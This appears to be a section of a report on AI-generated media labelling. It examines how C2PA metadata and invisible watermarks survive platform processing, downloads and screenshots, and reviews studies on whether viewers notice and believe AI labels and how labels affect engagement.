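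Rijsbosch and colleagues did not test share buttons, so this expectation is based on how the software works, not on measurements. It could fail if one version of an app shows labels and another does not. For example, Instagram's website showed no AI labels in June 2025, so someone who opened a shared link on a laptop would have missed a label that the sender could see on a phone. Sharing also doesn't make a label more prominent, so if the original post has its AI notice only in the description, the shared post will too.

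### Why metadata disappears

Platforms rarely keep a video in the form in which it arrives. The usual process removes metadata as a side effect:

1. The phone app or browser may compress the video before sending it.
2. The platform unpacks the file into frames and sound.
3. It compresses them again in several sizes, so that a phone on a slow connection can play a smaller version.
4. It writes each version to a new file. This file contains only the fields that the platform's software adds, so the old metadata disappears unless somebody has programmed the software to copy it.
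5. A user who downloads the post receives one of these new files.

Discarding metadata makes files smaller, so they cost less to store and send. It also protects privacy, since a photo's metadata can include where it was taken. Platforms had both reasons to discard metadata before realistic AI video existed, and neither involves hiding a file's origin. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google's image watermark, notes that metadata is often lost by accident.

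A signed metadata record contains a hash of the original content. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that compressing or converting an image invalidates the hash even if the picture looks the same. A platform that copied the old record into the new file would therefore serve a file that fails the C2PA check. To avoid this, the platform would have to sign a new record that describes its own processing and refers back to the old one. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms explore adding such records when they change a file after upload.

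The metadata can also disappear before any platform receives the file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that the download button in OpenAI's Sora kept a video's C2PA metadata, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. Most users would have no reason to think the two copies differed. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that the device used for uploading affected whether a platform labelled a file, which may have a similar cause.

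### Files downloaded from platforms

In October 2025, reporters generated a video with Sora for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They confirmed that its C2PA metadata named OpenAI and described the video as AI-generated, then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the metadata, and none gave users another way to see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to open, which called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. TikTok and LinkedIn had announced in 2024 that they would use this metadata to label AI-generated video.

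That test used one video from one generator. Platforms have since begun to label more of what they receive, but they do not seem to preserve much more of the marking. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts and checked the copies with the same four tools they had used on the originals. They could download the videos from Instagram, the images from X and everything from TikTok. They downloaded the YouTube videos from the area where creators manage their own videos.

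Most of the original marks had disappeared. Those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools can read survived, presumably because they are in the picture itself. Three of the ten generators, Google's, OpenAI's and Runway's, had added such a mark. For six others, including Grok, Adobe and Meta AI, the team had found no machine-readable mark except metadata. A Grok or Adobe image saved from X would therefore probably have no mark from the company that generated it.

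TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. Rijsbosch and colleagues found this label both in the ordinary metadata and with the public tool for checking C2PA records. Some of the YouTube copies also contained C2PA data. TikTok in effect solved the hash problem by signing the file after processing it, which shows that a very large platform can do this routinely.

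Neither test included uploading the downloaded copies to a second platform, so the result of reposting has to be inferred. The fan in the supplement example reposts from TikTok to Instagram, the route most likely to keep the video labelled. If TikTok labelled the video, the fan's copy should contain TikTok's C2PA record, and Instagram appears to have read C2PA metadata by September. If the fan instead reposted from Instagram to TikTok, the copy would contain neither the generator's metadata nor Instagram's label, so TikTok would have to find a watermark or recognise the content in some other way.

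Even the favourable route can fail in two ways. TikTok missed some of the test files, so it has no label to pass on for those. Instagram would also process the fan's upload, so a copy that a third person downloaded from Instagram would probably lack TikTok's record.

### How well invisible watermarks last

Nemecek and colleagues tested Pixel Seal, an open-source watermark from Meta, on 500 AI-generated images. Pixel Seal hides a message of 256 bits (ones and zeros) in a picture, which a decoder then reads. About half the bits will match by chance in an unmarked picture, so the team counted a watermark as present if at least 75% matched. The decoder found the watermark in every image, both after ordinary JPEG compression, when the worst image still had 97.3% of its bits correct, and after a 10% crop and resizing, when the worst had 90.2%.

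Evidence from real platforms supports these laboratory results. *SpecGuard* (2025), which introduces another research watermark, reports recovering close to 99% of the watermark's bits from images shared on X, Instagram and Facebook. However, its developers were testing their own product. The download check is more convincing because independent researchers tested watermarks that companies already use.

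Heavy cropping does more damage. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), written by employees of the company Original Pictures Technologies, compared openly available watermarks on 85 images. Cropping each image to the middle half of its width and height, which left a quarter of the picture, made the Video Seal watermark and every version of the TrustMark watermark unreadable.

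People can crop out a visible mark without meaning to hide anything. Cutting a widescreen clip down to a vertical one for TikTok leaves about a third of the picture and can remove a logo from the corner. OpenAI's visible watermark moves around the frame of a Sora video, but Indicator still found it easy to crop out.

A watermark detector can also report marks that aren't there. TrustMark's built-in detector reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. A platform that labelled everything this detector flagged would label many genuine photographs as AI-generated. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for a specific expected message instead. For a 256-bit watermark, about 65% of the bits would have to match to keep the chance of a false match below one in a million, assuming that each bit the detector reads from an unmarked image is as random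 as a coin toss. Checking for an expected message is easy if a generator puts the same "made with AI" message in everything it produces, but harder if every file has its own number, because the platform doesn't know which number to expect.

### Screenshots and screen recordings

A screenshot contains no metadata from the original, because the phone creates a new image from the pixels on its display. A screen recording includes TikTok's label if the label is visible on the screen, whereas an ordinary download has it only in the file's metadata. Many people crop the recording to remove the buttons and captions around the video, which may also remove the label.

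The invisible watermark has a good chance of surviving. Nemecek and colleagues imitated a screenshot by shrinking each of 500 images to 75% of its size, compressing it and enlarging it again. In the worst case, 90.6% of the watermark's bits were still correct. They did not imitate the blur, glare and tilt of a phone filming another screen, so the result is weak evidence of whether the watermark would survive that.

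Software can also recognise a recorded copy by looking up its fingerprint in a registry of known files, which doesn't require embedding anything in advance. Kazempourradi and colleagues simulated screen recordings of 120 video clips and searched for the originals in a registry of 443. Seven of the eight fingerprinting methods ranked the right original first for 82% to 99% of the clips, while the eighth found none.

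Reaction videos are much harder to match to the original. When the researchers placed a clip at half size on top of another video, the best method ranked the original first in only 20% of cases. If the fan films herself beside the supplement video, Instagram may be unable to match her video with a version it has already labelled.

### Paid-partnership tags

Neither The Washington Post nor Rijsbosch and colleagues examined whether disclosures of payment survive reposting. A "paid partnership" tag is part of the platform's record of the post, so it should appear when someone uses the share button and disappear when someone downloads the video and uploads it again. Nothing is likely to restore it on the second platform, because the marks in the file describe the video's origin, not payment.

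An influencer can avoid the problem by disclosing the fee in the video itself, as the FTC already prefers. If the influencer says "this is an ad" at the start and shows the words on screen, both stay in a download or screen recording unless someone cuts that part.

### Recovering a lost record through a watermark

The main proposed remedy for lost metadata is to pair it with a watermark, whose reference number leads checking software to a stored copy of the signed record. Young and colleagues worked through what such software could find. They considered the possible results of checking the metadata, the watermark and a fingerprint, and arrived at 60 combinations. Only 20 justify high confidence that the file is the one the signer signed, and they come down to two situations:

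- The signed record is attached to the file, its signature is valid and its hash matches the content.
- The watermark leads to a stored record, and the hash in that record matches the content.

If the watermark leads to a record but the hash does not match, confidence is low. A match based only on a fingerprint ranks lowest, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint and a small change in meaning may not alter the fingerprint. Young and colleagues advise companies to consider showing the public only high-confidence results, and to make the weaker ones available to forensic investigators. A platform that shows weaker results should clearly distinguish them from high-confidence ones.

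The Microsoft team does not spell out the difficulty this advice creates for reposts. Compression by a platform breaks the hash just as an edit does, so even if the watermark in the fan's copy leads to the right record, the result will normally count as low-confidence. The second situation on the list mainly helps when the metadata is lost but the picture is unchanged, as may happen with some ways of saving a file. The remedy therefore recovers information about most reposts, but its designers would hesitate to show it to viewers.

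The Microsoft team has good reason for caution. In one of its examples, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records the edit and adds a watermark. Software that reads only the watermark may describe the whole photograph as AI-generated, whereas with the full record it could show the original picture and the small area that changed. The team presents this as a deliberate attack, but it could also happen by accident. A photographer might use AI to erase a speck of dust, and a reader might save the picture from one platform and post it on another. Meta's "Made with AI" label caused a similar problem in 2024 even with the metadata intact.

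For many AI-generated videos, however, the high-confidence standard is stricter than viewers need. It establishes whether a file is an exact copy of what somebody signed. A viewer of the supplement video wants to know whether the woman is real, and a slight loss of quality in the copy doesn't change that. If the recovered record shows that AI generated the entire video, a platform could reasonably display a cautious notice such as "An earlier version of this video was AI-generated". If the record shows only an edit, the case for displaying no notice is stronger, unless the platform can show what changed.

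Recovery also requires more of a watermark than detection does, because the software must read the reference number exactly to find the right record. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested Pixel Seal at a setting that made the watermark hard to see. After JPEG compression, 98.8% of the bits were correct on average, more than enough to detect a watermark, but all 256 were correct in only 31.8% of the images. TrustMark, which includes extra bits for correcting errors, recovered the exact number from every image at its default strength. AudioSeal, a watermark for sound, holds only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different numbers. A service with more recordings than that cannot give each one its own number.

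Fingerprints can fill some of the gaps, but they become less reliable as the registry grows. If a registry holds *N* files and each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match, a search will produce *N × p* false matches on average. With ten million files and a probability of one in ten million, each search will produce an average of one false match. Keeping the risk of any false match in a search below 1% would require a probability of one in a billion per comparison. Even at the looser rate of one in ten million, the best method found only 75.5% of altered images in the benchmark.

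A file can also contain a watermark and a signed record that contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues signed each of their 500 watermarked AI images with a C2PA record that mentioned only editing in a photo program. The records were valid because C2PA does not require signers to declare the use of AI. The team submitted one of the images to the public C2PA checking tool, which presented it as edited by a person. The tool warned that it did not recognise the team's research certificate, but it could not read the watermark.

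The same contradiction could arise without intent to deceive if someone opens an AI image in an editing program that signs its exports without mentioning the image's origin. Nemecek and colleagues show that software can catch the contradiction by comparing the two signals. This worked on all 3,500 of their test images, although they used only one watermark, which was very durable. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a disagreement between the signals gives reviewers a concrete reason to investigate.

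### The need for every company to cooperate

Critics object that C2PA works only if every company that handles a file cooperates. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that it assumes a fairly stable and centralised environment, where the parties don't work against one another and many different sites preserve and interpret the metadata. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes C2PA's credentials as opt-in and "silent when absent".

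The tests support this criticism. In 2025, the Sora video had the right metadata and several of the platforms belonged to the coalition behind the standard, yet the metadata disappeared on every platform. Each repost also makes losing the metadata more likely. If four out of five services preserved it, a file that passed through three services would still have it only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

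Signed files can also become unverifiable over time, without any carelessness by a platform. Golaszewski and colleagues found that this had happened to some unchanged files, in certain cases within months, because a certificate had expired.

A watermark needs fewer companies to cooperate, because the services in the middle can ignore it as long as they do not crop or distort the picture too much. But the generator must still add it, and the last platform must have the right decoder and choose to use it. A small video site cannot use a watermark that only Google can read, however well it survives.

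The criticism is weaker as an argument against using C2PA at all. Most reposts pass through a few very large platforms, so the system could cover much of them even if some platforms don't cooperate. TikTok already signs its labels into files, and California's rule against knowingly stripping provenance data will soon give other large platforms a reason to preserve it.

Susser and colleagues instead propose using watermarks mainly to estimate how much AI-generated material circulates on a service, much as health authorities test wastewater to track a disease through a city. The estimate can still be useful when some watermarks are missing, provided that researchers know roughly how many are lost. It would help a regulator or a music-streaming company, but a person watching the fan's copy of the supplement video would still see nothing on the screen to indicate whether it was AI-generated.

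## Whether audiences notice labels and what labels change

When a label does appear on screen, its effect depends on the viewer, who may not notice it or may misunderstand it. Viewers who understand the label may still believe the content, or may stop believing it but share it anyway. A study of one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others. Most experiments on AI labels don't test whether people notice them, because they put the label where participants can hardly miss it.

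### What advertising research found about noticing

Much of what researchers know about whether people notice labels comes from older work on paid content. Wojdynski and Evans (2016) tested disclosures on online advertisements that looked like news articles. In their first experiment, with 242 people, more participants recognised the article as advertising when the disclosure appeared in the middle or at the bottom, and when it used the word "advertising" or "sponsored". In the second, which tracked the eye movements of 60 people, a disclosure in the middle drew more attention than one at the top or bottom. Readers may skip the space above a headline because websites usually fill it with menus and banners.

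Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens studied product placement on television. In a 2012 experiment with 116 viewers, a six-second notice made people more critical of the sponsored material, while a three-second notice only helped them recognise it as advertising. In a 2015 eye-tracking study of 149 viewers, a sentence of text with a logo worked best, and a logo alone worked worst. User tests of the EU icon had similar results, although its letters "AI" are far better known than the "PP" logo in the 2015 study.

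Labels are harder to notice in a social media feed, because people scroll quickly. Futurum Careers' *Can eye-tracking uncover the secrets of social media advertising* describes an experiment with a mock Instagram feed. Participants spent less time looking at sponsored posts than at ordinary ones, and those who noticed a "sponsored" label or an advertiser's button usually stopped engaging with the post. The researcher also interviewed participants, since people may skip a post because it doesn't interest them rather than because of its label.

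### Direct evidence on AI labels is thin

A comparable test of AI labels would let people scroll through a normal feed without mentioning AI, then check who had looked at the label or remembered it. In the experiments on belief described below, researchers instead showed participants posts or videos to judge, in some cases after explaining the label. So nobody can say with much confidence what share of Instagram or TikTok users notice an AI label as they scroll.

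Researchers have begun using eye tracking to study labels in the laboratory. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people AI-generated and real faces. Each face had a "Made with AI" label, a "Made by a human" label or no label, and some labels were wrong. The team tracked eye movements and used scalp electrodes to record the brain's electrical activity.

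Labels did not change how soon people first looked at a face, but they made people's eyes stop at more points, for a shorter time at each, without increasing total viewing time. Labelled faces also produced a stronger early brain response of a kind researchers associate with unexpected sights. Wrong labels produced a stronger later response, which researchers associate with re-evaluation. The measure of emotional response did not change.

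Mitrevska and colleagues argue that viewers can't tell AI faces from real ones and so depend on the label, but they chose AI faces that an earlier group of 169 people had reliably judged to be AI-generated. This may be why participants reacted to wrong labels at all, and a wrong label on a more convincing face might cause no such reaction. The study also doesn't show whether people would notice labels in a feed, since participants had little to look at besides the face and its label. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) uses similar methods to compare labels that appear before, during or after an advertisement, but it is also a laboratory study.

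*Signals of Provenance* (2025) reports interviews in which sighted and blind people visited AI-generated posts on real platforms and described how they made sense of the labels. Blind participants often missed the labels, and both groups had trouble finding disclosures inside menus. Interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but they do show that a label that is obvious to one user can be effectively absent for another.

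### What people take the label to mean

People mostly understand the basic message of AI labels. In earlier work by Epstein and colleagues, participants correctly associated "AI Generated" with content made by AI, and they associated "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" with an intent to mislead (summarised in Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*). Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs on 911 participants (the participant count comes from Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels*). Every design led people to think that AI had generated or edited the content, although they trusted some designs more than others.

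Viewers have difficulty judging how much AI was involved. Altay and Gilardi found that people trusted news headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by a person. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a creator who had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. The creator had not disclosed this and worried that viewers would assume the entire post was AI-generated and scroll past.

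*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) compared labels with three levels of detail in a study of 105 participants. More detail made the label seem more transparent but did not change how people engaged with the image. The subject of the image had more effect, as people trusted and engaged with low-stakes images more than high-stakes ones. These results are only indirect evidence about understanding, because people may find a label transparent and still get the wrong idea.

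Some viewers also confuse where media came from with whether it is true. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants confused the credibility of a provenance notice with the credibility of the media it described.

### Whether people believe labelled posts less

Labels modestly reduce belief. In *Implied Authenticity Effect* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with AI images and six with genuine news photographs. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place.

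The "AI-generated" label lowered these ratings by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings varied), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.42 standard deviations. Wittenberg and colleagues found a drop of 0.14 standard deviations for the same wording in the United States. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including the country, the date and the genuine photographs in their test.

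If people take the label to describe only the image, it should not make them doubt a true claim posted with an AI image. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the EU. Each person judged 24 posts, six for each combination of image (AI or human-made) and claim (true or false). One post paired an AI image with a true claim about Lady Gaga appearing in a television series. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw some wrong or missing labels.

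| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI image | Labels made people believe it less | Labels made people believe it less |
| Human-made image | No clear change | Labels made people believe it more |

Labels thus helped only with false claims that had AI images, one of the four kinds of post. Participants judged 84.9% of these correctly with a label and 82.1% without. Because most people rejected the claims even without a label, this gain of 2.8 percentage points meant about one-sixth fewer errors. Across all posts, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people took the label to mean "false" instead of thinking harder about the claim.

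Participants wanted labels all the same: 75.7% of those who had seen them in the experiment would like them on real platforms.

Studies of text have found similar effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels had limited effects beyond lowering perceived accuracy. In an experiment by Lin and Zhang with 433 people, disclosing AI use made correct science posts seem less credible. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* reports that disclosure made false posts seem more credible. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no such increase for false claims with labelled images, so this result may not extend beyond text about science.

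### Fakes that people know to be fake

Even viewers who accept that a video is fake may still use it as evidence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official who appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Before the video, participants read a warning that it was a deepfake, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or no warning.

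The table gives the share of participants who thought the person guilty and explained this by referring to the video.

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake (experiment 1) | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| Official, deepfake (experiment 2) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording (experiment 2) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake (experiment 3) | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
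| Influencer, real recording (experiment 3) | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

A control group in each of the first two experiments saw a version of the video in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Only 10% to 12% of them concluded from it that the official was guilty.

Many people who believed the warning still relied on the fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who had read the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still concluded from it that the official was guilty.

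The specific warning nevertheless removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect in the second experiment. Participants rated guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The average was 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 for the version with the noise. The general warning lowered the average almost as much, to 0.73, but it didn't make people any more likely to think the video was fake. It also made them doubt the real recording. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

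These results may not carry over to a social media feed. The groups were small, with 34 to 48 people each in the second experiment. The characters were invented, so some participants may have treated even a fake confession as part of the story they had to judge, which Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule out. But everyone in the warning groups got a full sentence and an explanation before the video began, and a small label beside a TikTok video would probably have less effect.

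Two related studies looked at other kinds of harm. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a fake witness who accuses somebody else of a crime. Giving people extra reasons to distrust the witness did not strengthen the deepfake warning. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in two countries in which viewers mostly recognized fake videos of politicians as fake, but the politicians' reputations still suffered.

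Labels seem to have even less effect on arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, surveyed 1,601 Americans. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports that the messages, on questions such as whether colleges should pay student athletes, shifted views by almost 10 points. Telling people that AI or a human expert had written the messages did not change the size of that shift, although most participants believed what they were told. This is only a limited objection to labels, because a sound argument is no worse if AI wrote it, while a confession that never happened is worthless as evidence.

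### Unlabelled posts can seem more real

If viewers expect fakes to have labels, they may trust unlabeled content more. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* distinguishes between concluding that an unlabeled picture is authentic and concluding that the information with it is true. Pennycook and colleagues had already found a similar effect in 2020 for fact-checkers' labels on headlines.

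Pawelczyk and colleagues found a small effect of the first kind. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images as slightly more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), or about a fifth of the direct effect of a label. The increase was statistically significant for genuine photographs, but for unlabelled AI images it was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The study was too small to show whether the two effects differ, which matters because more trust would be welcome only for genuine photographs.

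More worryingly, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that a real photograph with a false caption became more believable when other posts had AI labels. Participants may have assumed that the platform labels all false content, or may have been watching for AI so closely that they overlooked older tricks such as false captions. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines, so it may be specific to images.

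People also kept relying on labels when some were wrong or missing. Participants in the group with labelling errors were worse at spotting false claims with AI images than those in the group with correct labels. Participants also could not judge how reliable the labels were. In the correct-label group, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, though there were none. The question may have prompted some of these answers.

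Figures from Pawelczyk and colleagues give a rough estimate of when partial labelling does more harm than good. A label lowered the perceived authenticity of an AI image by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, and seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019. If a share *p* of all fakes is labelled, average belief in fakes falls when 0.091 × *p* is greater than 0.019 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above about 17%. The 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on risky subjects would be enough. But the estimate assumes that the effect on unlabelled images is the same at every share, and it leaves out real photographs with false captions. It also counts every fake equally, although unlabelled fakes are probably more often made to deceive.

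Each gap in the duties to label therefore does harm beyond leaving a post unlabelled. When the agency labels the supplement advertisement, viewers can judge it better. But if they get used to such labels, they may find an unlabelled copy, or a deepfake by a private user whom Article 50 exempts, a little more convincing.

### Likes, comments and shares

The largest study of engagement with real posts found modestly lower engagement for posts that disclosed AI. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) analysed behaviour on TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy and ran eight preregistered experiments. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* reports that the TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts that disclosed AI received 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall.

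Experiments are important here because such data can't fully rule out other differences between posts with and without a disclosure. They suggest that disclosure weakens the one-sided bond people feel with a creator they follow, partly because viewers think the creator made less effort. According to Science Says, participants saw 15.6% less effort and felt 14.5% less connected. The effect disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that seemed to require skill, such as Photoshop's neural filters. Carney et al. found that neither worries about quality nor a general dislike of AI explained the weaker bond.

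*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 325 and 371 participants viewed Instagram profiles. Sørensen explains in *AI labels reduce social media engagement* that people were less willing to like or share posts labeled as AI-generated or AI-enhanced. The drop was greatest for emotional content.

Other studies found no change. Gamage and colleagues' 911 participants were about as likely to like, comment on or share a post with or without a label. These studies may not conflict with the others. A survey of several hundred people, who only say what they would do, could easily miss a 7% drop that is clear in a million posts. Survey posts also often come from accounts that participants don't know, so there is no bond with the creator for a label to weaken.

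Lower engagement is useful if the post is deceptive, but the same label also reduces engagement with an honest creator's work.

### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

Creators who disclose AI use risk losing trust as well as likes, which gives them another reason to keep quiet. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, and less still when a third party exposed it. LeeYouk notes that disclosure reduced trust whether it was voluntary or compulsory. The experiments mostly concerned work, with people such as professors, managers and analysts, so the loss of trust may be larger or smaller for a creator on TikTok.

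That last result suggests that creators benefit from disclosing only when exposure is likely enough. For example, if exposure loses a creator twice as much trust as disclosure, concealment is the better choice unless the chance of exposure is more than 50%. In the September upload test, the platforms labelled between 41% (X) and 82% (Instagram) of undeclared files, and creators who remove the marks can expect to be labelled less often. Reliable detection by platforms would therefore catch undeclared content and also give creators a reason to declare it.

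In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American participants rated AI-generated headshots as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but disclosure lowered the ratings. People who use such pictures therefore have an incentive not to disclose that they are AI-generated.

Rules that make users responsible for disclosure therefore depend on people who have something to lose by disclosing, whereas the provider's automatic mark does not. Meta's promise not to reduce the reach of labelled posts may not fully protect creators, because recommendation systems commonly favour posts that people engage with. If enforced, a rule that applied to everyone would at least keep honest creators from being at a disadvantage to rivals who conceal their use of AI.

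### Labels about origin and labels that warn

Some labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how content was made, while others, such as "Misleading" or "False", warn about its effect. Wittenberg and colleagues found that both kinds reduce belief in the content. According to figures quoted by Pawelczyk and colleagues, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27, though the confidence intervals overlap. According to LeeYouk's summary, labels about origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Warnings, alone or combined with origin labels, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

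Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference in belief between the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" (0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations). But the comparison was not clean, because the text under the "Misleading" label also stated that AI had generated the media, so both groups learned about its origin. "Misleading" is also a fairly mild word, which the team chose partly because a platform might plausibly use it.

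Warnings that a post is misleading address deception better than AI labels do. They could flag a real photograph with a false caption, which an AI label never will, and they would leave alone a true story with an AI illustration. But someone has to judge whether a post is misleading, and neither a generator's provider nor software that only reads AI marks can do that. Platforms and fact-checkers would have to make that judgment, and they can assess far fewer posts than a machine can label. A wrong warning also does more damage than a wrong statement about origin.

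The present division of duties can therefore produce only origin labels in large numbers, and many viewers read them as warnings anyway. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest also certifying authentic content, as YouTube does when a video's C2PA metadata shows that a camera recorded it. Viewers might then rely less on a missing AI label as evidence that something is real.

### What the legal standards assume about viewers

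Article 50 and the FTC both call for disclosures that are hard to miss. Research on advertising supports their emphasis on placement, duration and plain words. But regulators still have no good measurements of how many people notice AI labels in a feed when the labels meet these standards.

The AI Act requires deployers to inform people, so a label can comply even if viewers still believe the video. The FTC, however, considers whether a labelled advertisement still misleads them. Clark and Lewandowsky's results support the FTC's doubts about disclaimers. If people convict an official because of a confession they know is fake, some buyers may also conclude that a supplement works because of a testimonial from a woman they know is invented. Nobody seems to have tested this for testimonials.

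The experiments also provide little evidence about children and older people, who may need labels most. Only four of Pawelczyk and colleagues' 877 participants were 65 or over, as were only 45 of the 1,354 in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey. Neither sample included children. Older participants in the German sample tended to rate the AI images as more authentic, even after allowing for differences in internet skills.
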